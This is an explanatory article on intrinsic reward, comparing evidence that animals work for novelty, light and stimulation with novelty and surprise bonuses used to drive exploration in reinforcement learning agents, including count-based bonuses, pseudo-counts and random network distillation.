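# Surprise, Novelty and Complexity as Intrinsic Reward in Animals and Artificial Agents

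## What it means for an experience to be its own reward

An intrinsic reward comes from an experience itself, not from anything the experience leads to. Psychologists use the idea to explain why animals explore, play and solve puzzles even when they get no food for it. Programmers use it to make software agents explore places where points or goals are rare. Researchers in both fields disagree about which property of an experience makes it rewarding. It could be its novelty, its unpredictability, its complexity, the uncertainty it resolves, or what the animal or agent learns from it. These properties are not distinguished in everyday speech or in much of the research literature.

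Dickson and Mittleman (2020), in *Stimulus Complexity and Mouse Strain Drive Escalation of Operant Sensation Seeking*, put male mice of two inbred strains into a chamber with two levers for an hour a day on 26 days. The mice always had free access to food and water, and pressing a lever produced neither. For 23 of the mice, pressing the right-hand lever switched off the main light and flashed the small lights above the levers for one to eight seconds, while the left-hand lever did nothing. For another 24, neither lever did anything, and these mice pressed the two about equally. In the group with the lights, mice of one strain pressed the right-hand lever significantly more than the left on 16 of the 26 days, and mice of the other strain did so on eight. Chance would produce only one or two such days at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the lights had an effect, though an inconsistent one.

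The artificial case is a program that moves through an abstract maze. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built the maze as a network of 61 states, three of which were goals, with three possible actions in each of the others. Their simulated agents started without a map and received nothing for getting closer to a goal. One version of the agent had a second reward, a number it computed whenever it reached a state, which was higher the less often it had been there before. It learned to choose actions that led to high numbers, so it headed for the parts of the maze it had visited least.

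### Inferring a reward and writing one

The word "reward" means something different in each case. Dickson and Mittleman showed that the flashing lights were a reinforcer, an event that makes the behaviour that produces it more frequent. This definition covers only behaviour, not pleasure. It also explains the design of the experiment. A restless mouse presses everything more, so the experiment needs a second lever that does nothing, and a mouse might simply prefer the right-hand side, so it also needs a group without lights.

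A candidate reinforcer can fail this test, so defining something as a reward doesn't settle whether it is one. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an early experiment in which rats could turn off the chamber light for five seconds by poking their snouts into a hole. The experimenters ran hour-long sessions every day of the week to give the rats time to learn the connection, but the rate of poking went down.

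An engineer can do this with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to whatever happens to the agent, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. Learning changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect over time. The agents in the maze kept two running estimates for every action, one of the goal rewards it would eventually lead to and one of the novelty rewards. They were more likely to choose actions with a larger weighted sum of the two.

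That novelty is rewarding is an empirical finding about rats but a design choice in artificial agents. If a programmer has written a reward for novelty, no experiment is needed to show that the agent has one, and the open question is what the agent will do because of it. With an animal, researchers observe the behaviour first and then hypothesize that a reward causes it, because evolution left no written reward function to look up. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes the two by the source of their rewards, which an engineer supplies to a machine, whereas biologists trace an animal's motivation back to evolution.

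Modirshanechi and colleagues did both in one study, because they also had people explore their maze, with pictures for states and money at the goals. They fitted four versions of the agent (one rewarded for novelty, one for surprise, one for information gain and one with no intrinsic reward) to the choices of two-thirds of the participants, and checked how well each predicted the choices of the remaining third. The novelty version did best for most of the 57 people whose data they analysed. The novelty reward is written into the simulated agent's program, but in people it is inferred from which of the four versions best predicts their choices. Modirshanechi and colleagues treat their model as a summary of the data and do not claim that it is the process in people's heads.

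### Extrinsic and intrinsic

An extrinsic reward is given for reaching an outcome set from outside the learning process, such as food, money or a game score. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own knowledge or history, regardless of what the outcome is useful for. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey of the field, describes an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on what the agent has experienced there before. For example, a goal in a maze worth four francs keeps that value on every visit, while the novelty of a state shrinks each time the agent returns to it.

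Engineers can use the intrinsic reward alone, so that the agent ignores any score, or add it to the extrinsic reward, in which case it is called an exploration bonus. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common method is to take a weighted sum of the two, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

Psychologists make a somewhat different distinction, between doing something for its own sake and doing it for what it brings. For example, one pupil may do mathematics homework out of interest, while another does the same homework for the grade. Intrinsic also does not mean internal. Hunger arises inside an animal's body and a battery gauge sits inside a robot, but a reward for eating or recharging is extrinsic because it depends on reaching a particular outcome, not on what the animal or robot knows.

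The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is even less clear in animals. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, argued that no sharp boundary separates the two kinds of reward signal and that they lie on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success. Food serves it directly, while exploration serves it later and less reliably. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, raise a more practical difficulty, using the example of a rhesus monkey that solves a colour discrimination task in return for a look at its surroundings. The monkey may enjoy the view or may expect it to reveal something useful, and it cannot tell us which. So when an experimenter calls a reward intrinsic in a mouse or a monkey, it is safest to take this to mean that the experiment itself offered no further reward.

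### A coin that is fair or two-headed

The properties that might make an experience rewarding are easiest to tell apart in an example small enough to calculate. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides. An observer knows this, gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, and watches someone toss the coin. The observer can be a person or a program, as long as it has a predictor, the part of an agent that assigns probabilities to what it will observe next. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin lands heads half the time, so the observer's probability of heads is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75, and its probability of tails is 0.25.

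Surprise is how improbable an observation was under the predictor, measured as minus the logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.75, heads carries −log₂ 0.75 = 0.415 bits of surprise and tails carries −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and proves that some of them are interchangeable under certain conditions. Programmed agents, for example, often predict a set of numbers and measure surprise as the squared error of the prediction. The paper shows that squared error ranks observations in the same order as the logarithm does if the predictor's probabilities follow a bell curve of fixed width.

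Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works, in this case about which coin it is. After heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. After tails it falls to zero, because a two-headed coin cannot land tails. The gain is the average of log₂(new probability / old probability) over the hypotheses, weighted by their new probabilities. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old. For heads it is 2/3 × log₂(4/3) + 1/3 × log₂(2/3) = 0.082 bits. For tails only the fair coin is left and its probability has doubled, so the gain is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

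| Event | Probability | Surprise | Probability afterwards that the coin is fair | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toss lands heads | 0.75 | 0.415 bits | 1/3 | 0.082 bits |
| First toss lands tails | 0.25 | 2 bits | 1 | 1 bit |
| Any toss after a tail, either side | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 bits |

Some writers, including the three taxonomists, weight the average by the old probabilities instead. A tail would then yield an infinite gain, because it rules out something the observer had thought quite possible. The version used for the coin agrees with the "wow", a unit that Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) describes one wow as a twofold change in the probability of a hypothesis. Itti and Baldi called information gain Bayesian surprise, which is unfortunate because the gain can be zero when surprise is large. Suppose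 either coin lands on its edge once in a thousand tosses. When that happens, the surprise is about 10 bits, but the observer learns nothing about which coin it is.

Uncertainty belongs to the moment before the toss. It is the surprise that the observer should expect on average, and its measure is entropy: 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. Part of this can teach the observer something. The expected information gain is 0.75 × 0.082 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.311 bits. The remaining 0.5 bits are irreducible noise, unpredictability that no amount of learning removes. If the coin is fair, even somebody who knew it to be fair would face 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss, and if it is two-headed that person would face none, which averages to half a bit. (The two terms in the sum for entropy also happen to come to 0.311 and 0.5. That is an accident of these particular numbers.)

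If the first toss lands tails, the coin is certainly fair, and every later toss carries 1 bit of surprise and no information gain. An agent rewarded for surprise could watch this coin forever and collect one bit of reward per toss. An agent rewarded for information gain would get nothing more from it, and neither would one rewarded for learning progress, the improvement of its predictor over time. Barto and colleagues give the equivalent example of a television screen full of snow, where each frame is extremely improbable but the viewer soon gets bored. Engineers call the attraction of some artificial agents to such a source the noisy TV problem.

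After ten heads in a row, the probability that the coin is fair has fallen to 1 in 1,025, and each further head brings hardly any surprise. A tail at that point would carry 11 bits of surprise and 10 bits of information gain. The edge landing was about as surprising but brought no information gain, so surprise alone does not determine how instructive an event is.

Novelty is how seldom a state or stimulus has occurred before, whether or not anyone expected it. If the observer has never seen this coin tossed, heads and tails are equally novel on the first toss, although tails is almost five times as surprising. After a thousand tosses of a coin that has proved fair, neither side is novel, but each still carries 1 bit of surprise. Barto and colleagues distinguish the two by mechanism. To detect novelty, a brain or a program must compare what it meets with what it has stored, and to detect surprise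 it must compare what it meets with a prediction. Their everyday example is a driver who thinks the key fob has just unlocked the car and then finds the door locked, which is surprising but not novel.

### Attending, learning and working

A coin that lands tails may make an observer look up and change their mind about the coin, but neither reaction shows that the observer would act to get another toss. Ivan Pavlov described how dogs turn towards a new stimulus, and called this the "What-is-it?" reflex. Animals attend to threats as readily as to rewards, so turning towards a stimulus does not show that the animal finds it rewarding. Likewise, an infant's longer look at an unexpected event is, by itself, only evidence of attention.

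Learning from an event is also different from finding it rewarding. *Novelty is not surprise* describes a model fitted to people's decisions and brain activity as they found their way through a sequence of choices. In the model, surprise set the pace of learning, so people revised their picture of the environment faster after an unexpected result, while novelty drew them to explore. If the model is right, these people learned a good deal from surprise without seeking it.

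An event is shown to be reinforcing only when a subject works to obtain it, but the work can be as slight as a glance if the glance produces the event. In *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, adults made pictures appear on a screen by looking at one of two buttons. One button produced a plain blue rectangle in an unpredictable place, and the other produced a different complex picture each time, always in the same place. One group of 15 adults looked at the button for new pictures 35 times on average, and at the button for the rectangle 15 times. The experimenters interpreted this to mean that novelty attracted the adults more than surprise did, but the new pictures were also more complex than the rectangle, which could explain some or all of the preference.

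## Do animals work for stimulation alone?

Clark Hull's drive reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the late 1930s and the 1940s, implies that animals do not work for stimulation alone. Psych Web's *Competence Motivation* explains that Hull believed all motivation serves to reduce uncomfortable states of drive or tension. Hunger is such a state. Food relieves it, and the relief makes a rat more likely to repeat whatever it did to get the food. A flash of light relieves no bodily need, so by this theory it should not reinforce behavior unless the animal has learned to connect it with something that relieves one.

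In early experiments, rats delayed eating or endured pain to explore. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) describes a 1925 experiment in which Dashiell deprived rats of food for 24 hours, then returned them to their cages, where food was freely available. If the cage had fresh bedding, the rats explored it before eating. In work Warden published in 1931, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed a floor that gave them painful shocks in order to explore new areas.

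One way to save the theory was to add curiosity to the list of basic drives. Kidd and Hayden note that some behaviourists did this, which in effect meant giving up on finding a cause for curiosity. In 1954, Daniel Berlyne defined curiosity as a drive that novel stimuli arouse and continued exposure to them reduces. By this definition, animals explore to reduce the drive, but an animal that wanted only to keep its drives low would do better to avoid novel things.

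### Puzzles, windows and lights

In 1950 Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle that required them to work six catches, clasps and levers in the right order, and they got no food for solving it. According to Nagel, they handled it avidly until they could solve it with high accuracy, and Harlow saw no difference between their learning curve and that of hungry or thirsty animals. Restlessness could explain why the monkeys handled the puzzle, but they would not have got better at a fixed sequence of six moves unless something about the activity reinforced the right ones. Harlow called this a "manipulatory motive", but the term doesn't explain the behaviour. The puzzle offered movement, touch, sound and success, and any of them could have been the reward.

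In 1953, Robert Butler's monkeys learned to tell two colours apart when the reward was a look at their surroundings. Psych Web describes a similar setup, in which rhesus monkeys in a small closed room pressed a bar many times to look out of a small window. The reward is easier to identify here, but the monkeys may expect the view to be useful, or may simply want to get out of the room.

In 1953 Girdner and Henderson reported that animals in a dark or dimly lit chamber pressed a bar more when each press briefly raised the brightness. Until then, according to Russell's *An Analysis of Response-Contingent Light Change Reinforcement* (1971), researchers had mostly thought that rats and mice dislike light. Kish confirmed the effect in mice in 1955. The effect persisted during extinction, a test with the reward switched off, which showed that the mice had learned something.

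Barnes and Baron then varied what the animal saw. In their 1961 experiment on mice, pressing a lever displayed a circle, a square, an X, a random choice from these or, for some mice, nothing. Dickson and Mittleman report that every pattern was reinforcing compared with no pattern, and that pressing increased with the pattern's complexity. The mice had 18 minutes with the lever before this test and 18 minutes of extinction after it. The differences between the groups seem to have lasted into extinction, but Barnes and Baron did not analyse that part separately. In another experiment that year, they let animals earn 0, 4, 9, 16 or 25 lights before extinction. The number of lights appeared to affect later pressing, with a peak at about 16, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

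### Food, excitement and escape

An animal that has always eaten in the light might work for light because it associates light with food. Psychologists call a stimulus that becomes rewarding this way a secondary reinforcer. Roberts, Marx and Collier tested this explanation in 1958 by feeding some rats in light and others in darkness for 30 days. Russell reports that this made no difference to how well switching a light on or off later reinforced pressing. Two other teams paired a light with food or with eating, but this did not make the light a reinforcer. Secondary reinforcers also lose their effect soon after the food stops, whereas in several experiments pressing for light increased from one session to the next.

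One result, however, suggested that rats work for light because they associate it with food. Hurwitz and Appel found in 1959 that rats accustomed to eating in the light pressed more for it in their first session than a comparison group did. But these rats had come from a lit room into a dark chamber, while the comparison group had come from a dark room, so the difference may have had nothing to do with food.

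Berlyne argued that food does not explain play and exploration, because they appear too early in life for an animal to have learned them by satisfying other needs. Nagel adds that octopuses touched clams more when hungry but explored plastic toys just as eagerly whether hungry or not.

Excitement is a more serious rival explanation. If light makes a rat more active, the rat will hit the bar more often even if it does not find the light rewarding. Researchers test this with yoked controls, animals that receive each light when a partner earns it, regardless of what they are doing. If the light only excites the animals, both groups should press equally. Russell's review lists three studies, published between 1956 and 1964, in which the animals that earned the light pressed significantly more than their yoked partners. Only one of these studies, which lasted a single session, found that yoked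 animals clearly pressed more than animals that got no light. In a similar test, Kish gave his control mice 150 brief lights at ten-second intervals. Their pressing rose, but not significantly, and three mice that already pressed a lot accounted for the rise.

In 1964, Church pointed out a weakness in yoked controls. Some animals may be more excitable than others. An excitable animal that controls the light can press, get excited by the light and press again. An excitable yoked animal can't enter this loop because its presses don't turn on the light, so excitement alone could produce a difference between the groups. Russell thought this mattered little here because neither group became much more active.

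Adding a second lever that does nothing is another way to test whether the light merely excites the animal into pressing more. In more than a dozen experiments, rats or mice preferred the lever that turned on the light. Kiernan objected that the animal is still touching that lever when the light comes on, so any excitement will go into pressing it. If excitement were the only cause, the preference should disappear in extinction, when the lever no longer turns on the light. After a single session with the light, it disappeared in about half of the experiments. After several sessions, the animals usually kept pressing more than the controls, though the difference always shrank and was often no longer significant. None of these tests is decisive alone, but excitement explains them poorly as a group.

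Escape and anxiety are harder to test. A light does not open the chamber, so a rat cannot be pressing to get out, but it might press because the light calms it. In that case the light should work best in a strange chamber and lose its value as the rat settles down. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* reports the opposite, that light is a better reinforcer once the animals have had time to get used to the chamber. The paper attributes this to the other new things in the chamber, which have by then lost their interest and no longer compete with the light. Dashiell's hungry rats were also in a familiar place, their own cages, when they explored. This is fairly good evidence that anxiety isn't why rats press for light, but it doesn't settle why a monkey in a closed room wants to look out.

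### The light or the change

Russell concludes that rats' preferences for light or dark develop too slowly to explain much of what happens in the short daily sessions that most experiments on light reinforcement use. Lockard, the main advocate of explaining the results by such preferences, kept albino rats for at least 12 days in a box where one lever turned a light on and another turned it off. For the first day or more they spent most of their time in the light, however bright it was. With the brightest lights they ended up almost always in the dark, but the shift took several days. When he tested albino rats for only an hour a day, they spent about half the time or more in the light throughout 25 sessions. Rats with pigmented eyes showed little consistent preference.

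Turning a light off is a more direct test. If rats press for light, turning it off should not reinforce pressing, but if they press for a change, turning it on or off should. Glow found in 1970 that three seconds of light and three seconds of darkness at first reinforced pressing about equally in pigmented rats, but that over further sessions light became less reinforcing and darkness more so. Goodrick found much the same in albino rats. Barto and colleagues cite Glow for the claim that light offset reinforces more or less as well as onset.

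In most experiments where the change lasted only as long as the press, usually a second or less, turning a light on was reinforcing and turning it off was not. Russell suspected that duration was the reason and pointed to two of Eacker's experiments. When the change lasted as long as the press, Eacker's albino rats averaged about 18 presses for light and fewer than five for darkness. When it lasted two seconds, they averaged about eight for light and five for darkness. The difference shrank only because light became less effective. The results for offset therefore show that change can be reinforcing without added light, though light may also be reinforcing in itself.

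Light may appeal to animals partly because it lets them see. Rats wearing translucent white lenses pressed less for light than rats wearing clear ones, and in some experiments light was more rewarding in a chamber with patterned walls. Most researchers, though, used plain chambers with little to look at.

Russell came to favour a different explanation, that the rats were working for control over the light. He had tested for a drive for change and a curiosity drive by varying what the rats experienced before they could press, and the results fitted neither. In 1959, Robert White had proposed a similar motive to have an effect on one's surroundings, which he called effectance. Unlike hunger, it does not come from deprivation and is never really satisfied. Yoked controls cannot rule out an explanation based on control, because an animal whose partner triggers the lights has no control over them.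 But a simple liking for control does not explain why rats tire of one light and then start working again for another.

### How strong, and for how long

Animals that work for stimulation tire of it quickly. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* attributes the failure of its early experiment with darkness to long daily sessions. In later experiments, rats spent ten sessions getting used to the chamber, then poked for five seconds of light in half-hour sessions. They poked most in the first six minutes and then slowed down. At the start of the next session, they poked more than they had at the end of the previous one.

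Psychologists call this decline habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. To check that the rats were not just tired, the experimenters moved the light from the front of the chamber to the back after 30 minutes, and poking rose above its usual level for that time. It also rose during a loud warbling tone, although the light stayed the same. Neither moving the light nor playing the tone would have relieved tired muscles or dazzled eyes.

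The same team found that rats poked more when a light was available only about once every six minutes than when every poke produced one. With food, more frequent rewards generally lead to more responding. The experimenters attribute the difference to habituation, since a rarer light stays novel for longer. Their comparison also changed how many pokes a rat made for each light, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment that moved the light. They also concluded that rats habituate faster to light than to food, but they did not compare the two directly. They inferred this partly from the failure of their first method, which they believe would have shown a strong effect with food or water.

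Habituation occurs with food rewards as well. In one study, people clicked on a square for food, praise or pictures until their clicking fell to less than a third of its initial rate. The experimenters then changed something, such as the kind of reward or the colour of the screen, and 89 per cent of those who got a change clicked more.

Habituation isn't inevitable within a session. Dickson and Mittleman also had one group of mice whose presses made both levers retract for three-quarters of a second, and another whose presses produced both the retraction and the flashing lights. Over the last four of the 26 days, both groups pressed more as the hour went on, while mice that got only the lights pressed at a steady rate. Mice that got the combination preferred the working lever on 23 days in one strain and 20 in the other.

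Dickson and Mittleman attribute this to complexity, which they measured by the number of senses and events involved. But retracting levers, which they ranked above the lights, produced a preference on only four days in one strain and three in the other, fewer than the lights did. By the end of the experiment, only the combination had produced significantly more pressing than no stimulus. The combination clearly worked best, but their ranking of the simpler stimuli is doubtful.

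Olsen and Winder (2009), in *Operant Sensation Seeking Engages Similar Neural Substrates to Operant Drug Seeking*, found that changing lights were a more durable reinforcer than the older work would suggest. Their mice kept responding on a progressive ratio schedule, where each reward requires more presses than the last, and when they had longer access to the lights. They also resisted extinction. Dickson and Mittleman summarise a later experiment by Olsen and Winder in which flashing lights with the sound of a pump reinforced pressing, but a still light did not.

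Some laboratories now use the task as a tool. *Non-motor symptoms associated with progressive loss of dopaminergic neurons* (2024), a study of a mouse model of Parkinson's disease, adopted it because it tests learning without depriving animals of food or water.

Animals work harder for some stimuli than for others. *Amphetamine Administration into the Ventral Striatum Facilitates Behavioral Interaction* (2010) notes that visual signals can reward rats without any training, but its research team knew of no report that plain tones can. After an injection of amphetamine into the brain, rats pressed much more for visual signals and only slightly more for a tone. In *Strain and sex dependent effects of isolation housing relative to environmental enrichment*, Dickson and Mittleman (2021) found that the effect of living alone in a bare cage on how hard mice worked for lights depended on their strain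 and sex. If a need for stimulation built up like hunger, animals from dull surroundings should generally work harder for lights.

Russell called light a comparatively weak reinforcer, citing experiments with schedules of reinforcement, the rules that fix which presses earn a reward. He gave this weakness as one reason why animals stop pressing so soon once the light no longer comes. Another was the apparatus, since a rat that presses for food must also go and eat it, while a light arrives at once and leaves nothing to collect. Rats that press for electrical stimulation of the brain also give up quickly, but they take longer if they have to collect the stimulation as they would food. Even so, animals seem to work for a brief, plain light for several minutes at a time, and the light recovers some of its value between sessions. Flashing lights and moving levers kept mice working for an hour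 a day for nearly four weeks. Dashiell's experiment is still the closest to a direct comparison with food, and in it hungry rats put fresh bedding ahead of food, but only for a while.

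## Novelty as a reward

Rats that have tired of poking to turn on a light poke more again when the light comes on in a different place, as one would expect if the reward were novelty. Novelty and surprise can each occur without the other. Someone entering a hotel room for the first time expects a room they have never been in, so the room is novel but not surprising. Someone who runs into their dentist on a beach abroad is surprised to see them there, even though the dentist's face is familiar.

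Novelty also changes more slowly than surprise. *Novelty is not surprise* points out that a sudden change in the world can immediately make a previously expected event surprising, while a familiar thing takes a long time to become novel again.

### Counting visits

The simplest way to reward an agent for novelty is to count its visits to each state and give it a reward of 1/√N, where N is the count. The reward falls from 1 when N is 1 to 0.1 when N is 100 and 0.01 when N is 10,000.

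The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of N independent observations shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The bonus therefore tracks how wrong the agent's estimates may still be. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm by Strehl and Littman that adds such a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The algorithm guarantees a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. A bonus of 1/N falls to 0.01 after 100 visits, and Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks this fast can't give this kind of guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

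A plain count ignores how much else has happened, so *Novelty is not surprise* uses relative frequency. For its maze of 11 states, it defines novelty as −log[(n + 1)/(t + 11)], where n is the number of times the state has occurred and t is the total number of steps. A state that has occurred five times in five steps has a novelty of 1.4 bits, and one that has occurred five times in 500 steps has 6.4 bits, whereas a count bonus would be the same for both. A state's relative novelty can also rise while the agent stays away from it. The formula resembles the one for surprise, but it uses the state's overall frequency instead of its probability given the agent's previous state and action.

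### Images that never repeat

Counting fails when the states are images. In a video game, almost every frame differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they calculated from a predictor's estimates of how likely each frame is. Their predictor ignores the order of the frames.

Let p be the probability of a frame before the agent sees it, and p′ its probability just after the predictor has trained on it once. If the predictor were simply counting, and N of the n frames so far had been this one, then p would be N/n and p′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues treat N and n as unknowns and solve for them. The first equation gives n = N/p. Substituting this into the second gives p′(N/p + 1) = N + 1, and therefore

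N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p).

The pseudo-count N estimates how many times an agent has seen a frame from how much one more viewing raises the probability a density model assigns to that frame. N is close to zero, and the frame is novel, if the viewing multiplies a tiny probability many times over, while N is large if the probability hardly changes.

For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, the probability of heads before the first toss is 0.75. After one head it would be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, so the pseudo-count of heads is 0.75 × 1/6 divided by 1/12, which is 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for tails. The observer has not seen any tosses, but predicts like someone who has seen two, with 1.5 heads and 0.5 tails. If the first toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the probability of heads stays at 0.5 from then on. The pseudo-count of heads is then infinite and the bonus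 for heads is zero, although the observer has never seen this coin land heads.

With this predictor, the pseudo-count reflects how much is left to learn rather than how often something has happened. Bellemare and colleagues prove that when a predictor averages over several hypotheses, as this one does, the information gain from an observation is at most 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count.

Other predictors give a pseudo-count much closer to a real count. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) work through a predictor that keeps a tally for each of four labels, starting each at one. Its pseudo-count for a label equals the number of times the label has appeared, plus one. An agent that tallied heads and tails like this would keep earning a shrinking bonus from a fair coin forever. Whether a pseudo-count bonus rewards novelty or learning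 therefore depends on the predictor.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent waited for 250,000 frames, moved up for 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time and grew roughly in line with the real count. By the end, the chicken had reached the top 1,285 times and had been at the bottom, where it starts, about 140,000 times. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers, and the ratio between them differed from the ratio between the real counts. The pseudo-count for the top rose slightly during the second wait because frames with the chicken at the top and at the bottom are similar.

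The predictor also has to learn more and more slowly, which *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) had to deal with when it used a neural network as the predictor. If each viewing instead moved a frame's predicted probability, p, a fixed 1 per cent of the way towards 1, the formula would give a pseudo-count of 99p. The pseudo-count of a frame that makes up a tenth of everything the agent sees would then stay at about 10, however many times the frame appeared.

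### Copying a random network

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used two neural networks to reward novelty without estimating probabilities. The first network has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second learns to produce the same list from the images the agent sees. The agent's reward is the squared difference between the two lists. The second network copies the first less accurately on images unlike those it has trained on, so a large difference suggests novelty.

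Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They trained the copying network on zeros mixed with varying numbers of one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant. The network's error on new images of the other digit was smaller when the training set included more examples of it.

A network's prediction error can be large because it was trained on few similar examples, because the right answer is partly random, because the network cannot represent the answer, or because training has gone badly. Only the lack of examples indicates novelty. Training the network to copy the output of a fixed random network removes randomness and lack of capacity as causes, because the random network always gives the same output for the same image and a network of the same design can represent that output. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image doesn't have this protection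 and can fall into the noisy TV problem. A source of endless different images could still attract an agent rewarded for copying errors, though, because each image is new.

Burda and colleagues discuss the objection that a good enough copying network might learn to match the random one on every possible image, which would make the reward disappear everywhere. They answer that ordinary training did not do this with the digits. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists the fading of the reward and the need to initialise the random network properly as the method's two serious drawbacks. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the reward more consistent by drawing the target network's outputs from a normal distribution.

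Engineers have since adapted these ideas to language models. *Count Counts* (2025) adds a count-based bonus when training models to reason, but filters it in three stages because rewarding almost everything would encourage aimless exploration. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies a pseudo-count to a search through possible reasoning steps. A small network estimates how familiar the model's internal state is, and the search favours less familiar steps.

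### New in which respects?

If you meet your dentist on the beach, the face is familiar but the combination of face and place is new. Measuring novelty requires deciding which differences count. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed this question. In their method, the choice of predictor determines which images count as similar, and they hoped that understanding this effect better would lead to predictors better suited to exploration. Their predictor worked on pixels. In the Atari game Freeway, a few pixels can show whether the chicken has crossed the road, while passing cars change many more pixels without changing anything important.

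One current method, E3B, limits which differences count as novel. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that E3B measures novelty in features from an inverse-dynamics model, a network that learns to infer which action the agent took from what it saw before and after. These features should mostly capture things the agent can affect.

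Engineers also have to choose which past experience to use when judging whether a state is new. According to the same paper, a global bonus compares the state with everything the agent has ever experienced, while an episodic bonus starts afresh with each attempt at the task. A method called NovelD combines the two by rewarding the agent for moving to a state that is sufficiently more novel by the global measure, but only on the first visit to that state in the current attempt. The rats' light regained only some of its value between sessions, so it fits neither kind exactly.

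Something can also be varied without being informative. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never. The machine also has a display of random digits and colours whose workings the agent already knows. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between keeping the display and finding out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark. They prove that, over any finite period of at least 64 steps, an agent that maximizes the count bonus based on their four tallies will choose the display. The proof covers one kind of predictor and the best possible policy for it, not what an agent would learn to do in practice. With no time limit, the preference disappears because the total reward is infinite either way.

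### Approach and avoidance

Animals also avoid new things (neophobia). A rat typically eats only a little of an unfamiliar food at first, which limits the harm if the food is poisonous. A bonus of 1/√N cannot produce this avoidance, because it is never negative. Burda and colleagues found that their novelty-rewarded agents sought out the kind of danger an animal must avoid to survive. Once an agent had collected the points it could reliably get in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, it would often jump back and forth over a moving skull, pass between laser gates and step on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such situations remain novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

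Presumably an animal's response to something new is a balance between approach and avoidance. This makes some older findings harder to interpret. For example, light may work better as a reward in a familiar chamber because the rats are no longer wary of the place, rather than because fewer new things compete with it, as the experimenters thought.

### Novelty and dopamine

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in short bursts when a reward is better than expected. The bursts closely match the reward prediction error, which many reinforcement learning programs use to update their estimates. But the neurons also respond to sudden lights and sounds that have never come with a reward, and the response usually fades with repetition.

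Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, suggested that dopamine neurons carry information about bonuses as well as ordinary reward. Exploration bonuses make new things worth approaching for their own sake. An agent gains a shaping bonus on reaching a promising state and loses the bonus on leaving. Shaping bonuses therefore cancel out over a whole route, so they can guide learning without changing which route is best. If they are right, the brain adds a bonus for novelty to ordinary reward, much as engineers do for artificial agents.

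*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* reports evidence that fits this proposal. When people chose between options for reward, the model that best fitted their choices gave new options a higher starting value than options they had seen beforehand. This novelty bonus was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, which also processes reward. The activity was related to people's self-reported novelty seeking.

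Barto and colleagues think the term "novelty response" confuses novelty with surprise. A sudden noise in a quiet laboratory may be both novel and surprising. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes a brain-scanning experiment in which the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons responded to new stimuli, but not to stimuli that were merely rare or unpleasant. A later experiment found a response to new stimuli only when they were unexpected.

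This second result is what we would expect if novelty were a reward, although it may seem to favour surprise. Dopamine neurons respond little to a reward that the animal fully expects, so they should also respond little to fully expected novelty, like that of the hotel room. A pure surprise signal, however, should also respond to rare stimuli. Together, the two experiments suggest a signal for novelty beyond what the animal expects, though they were separate studies.

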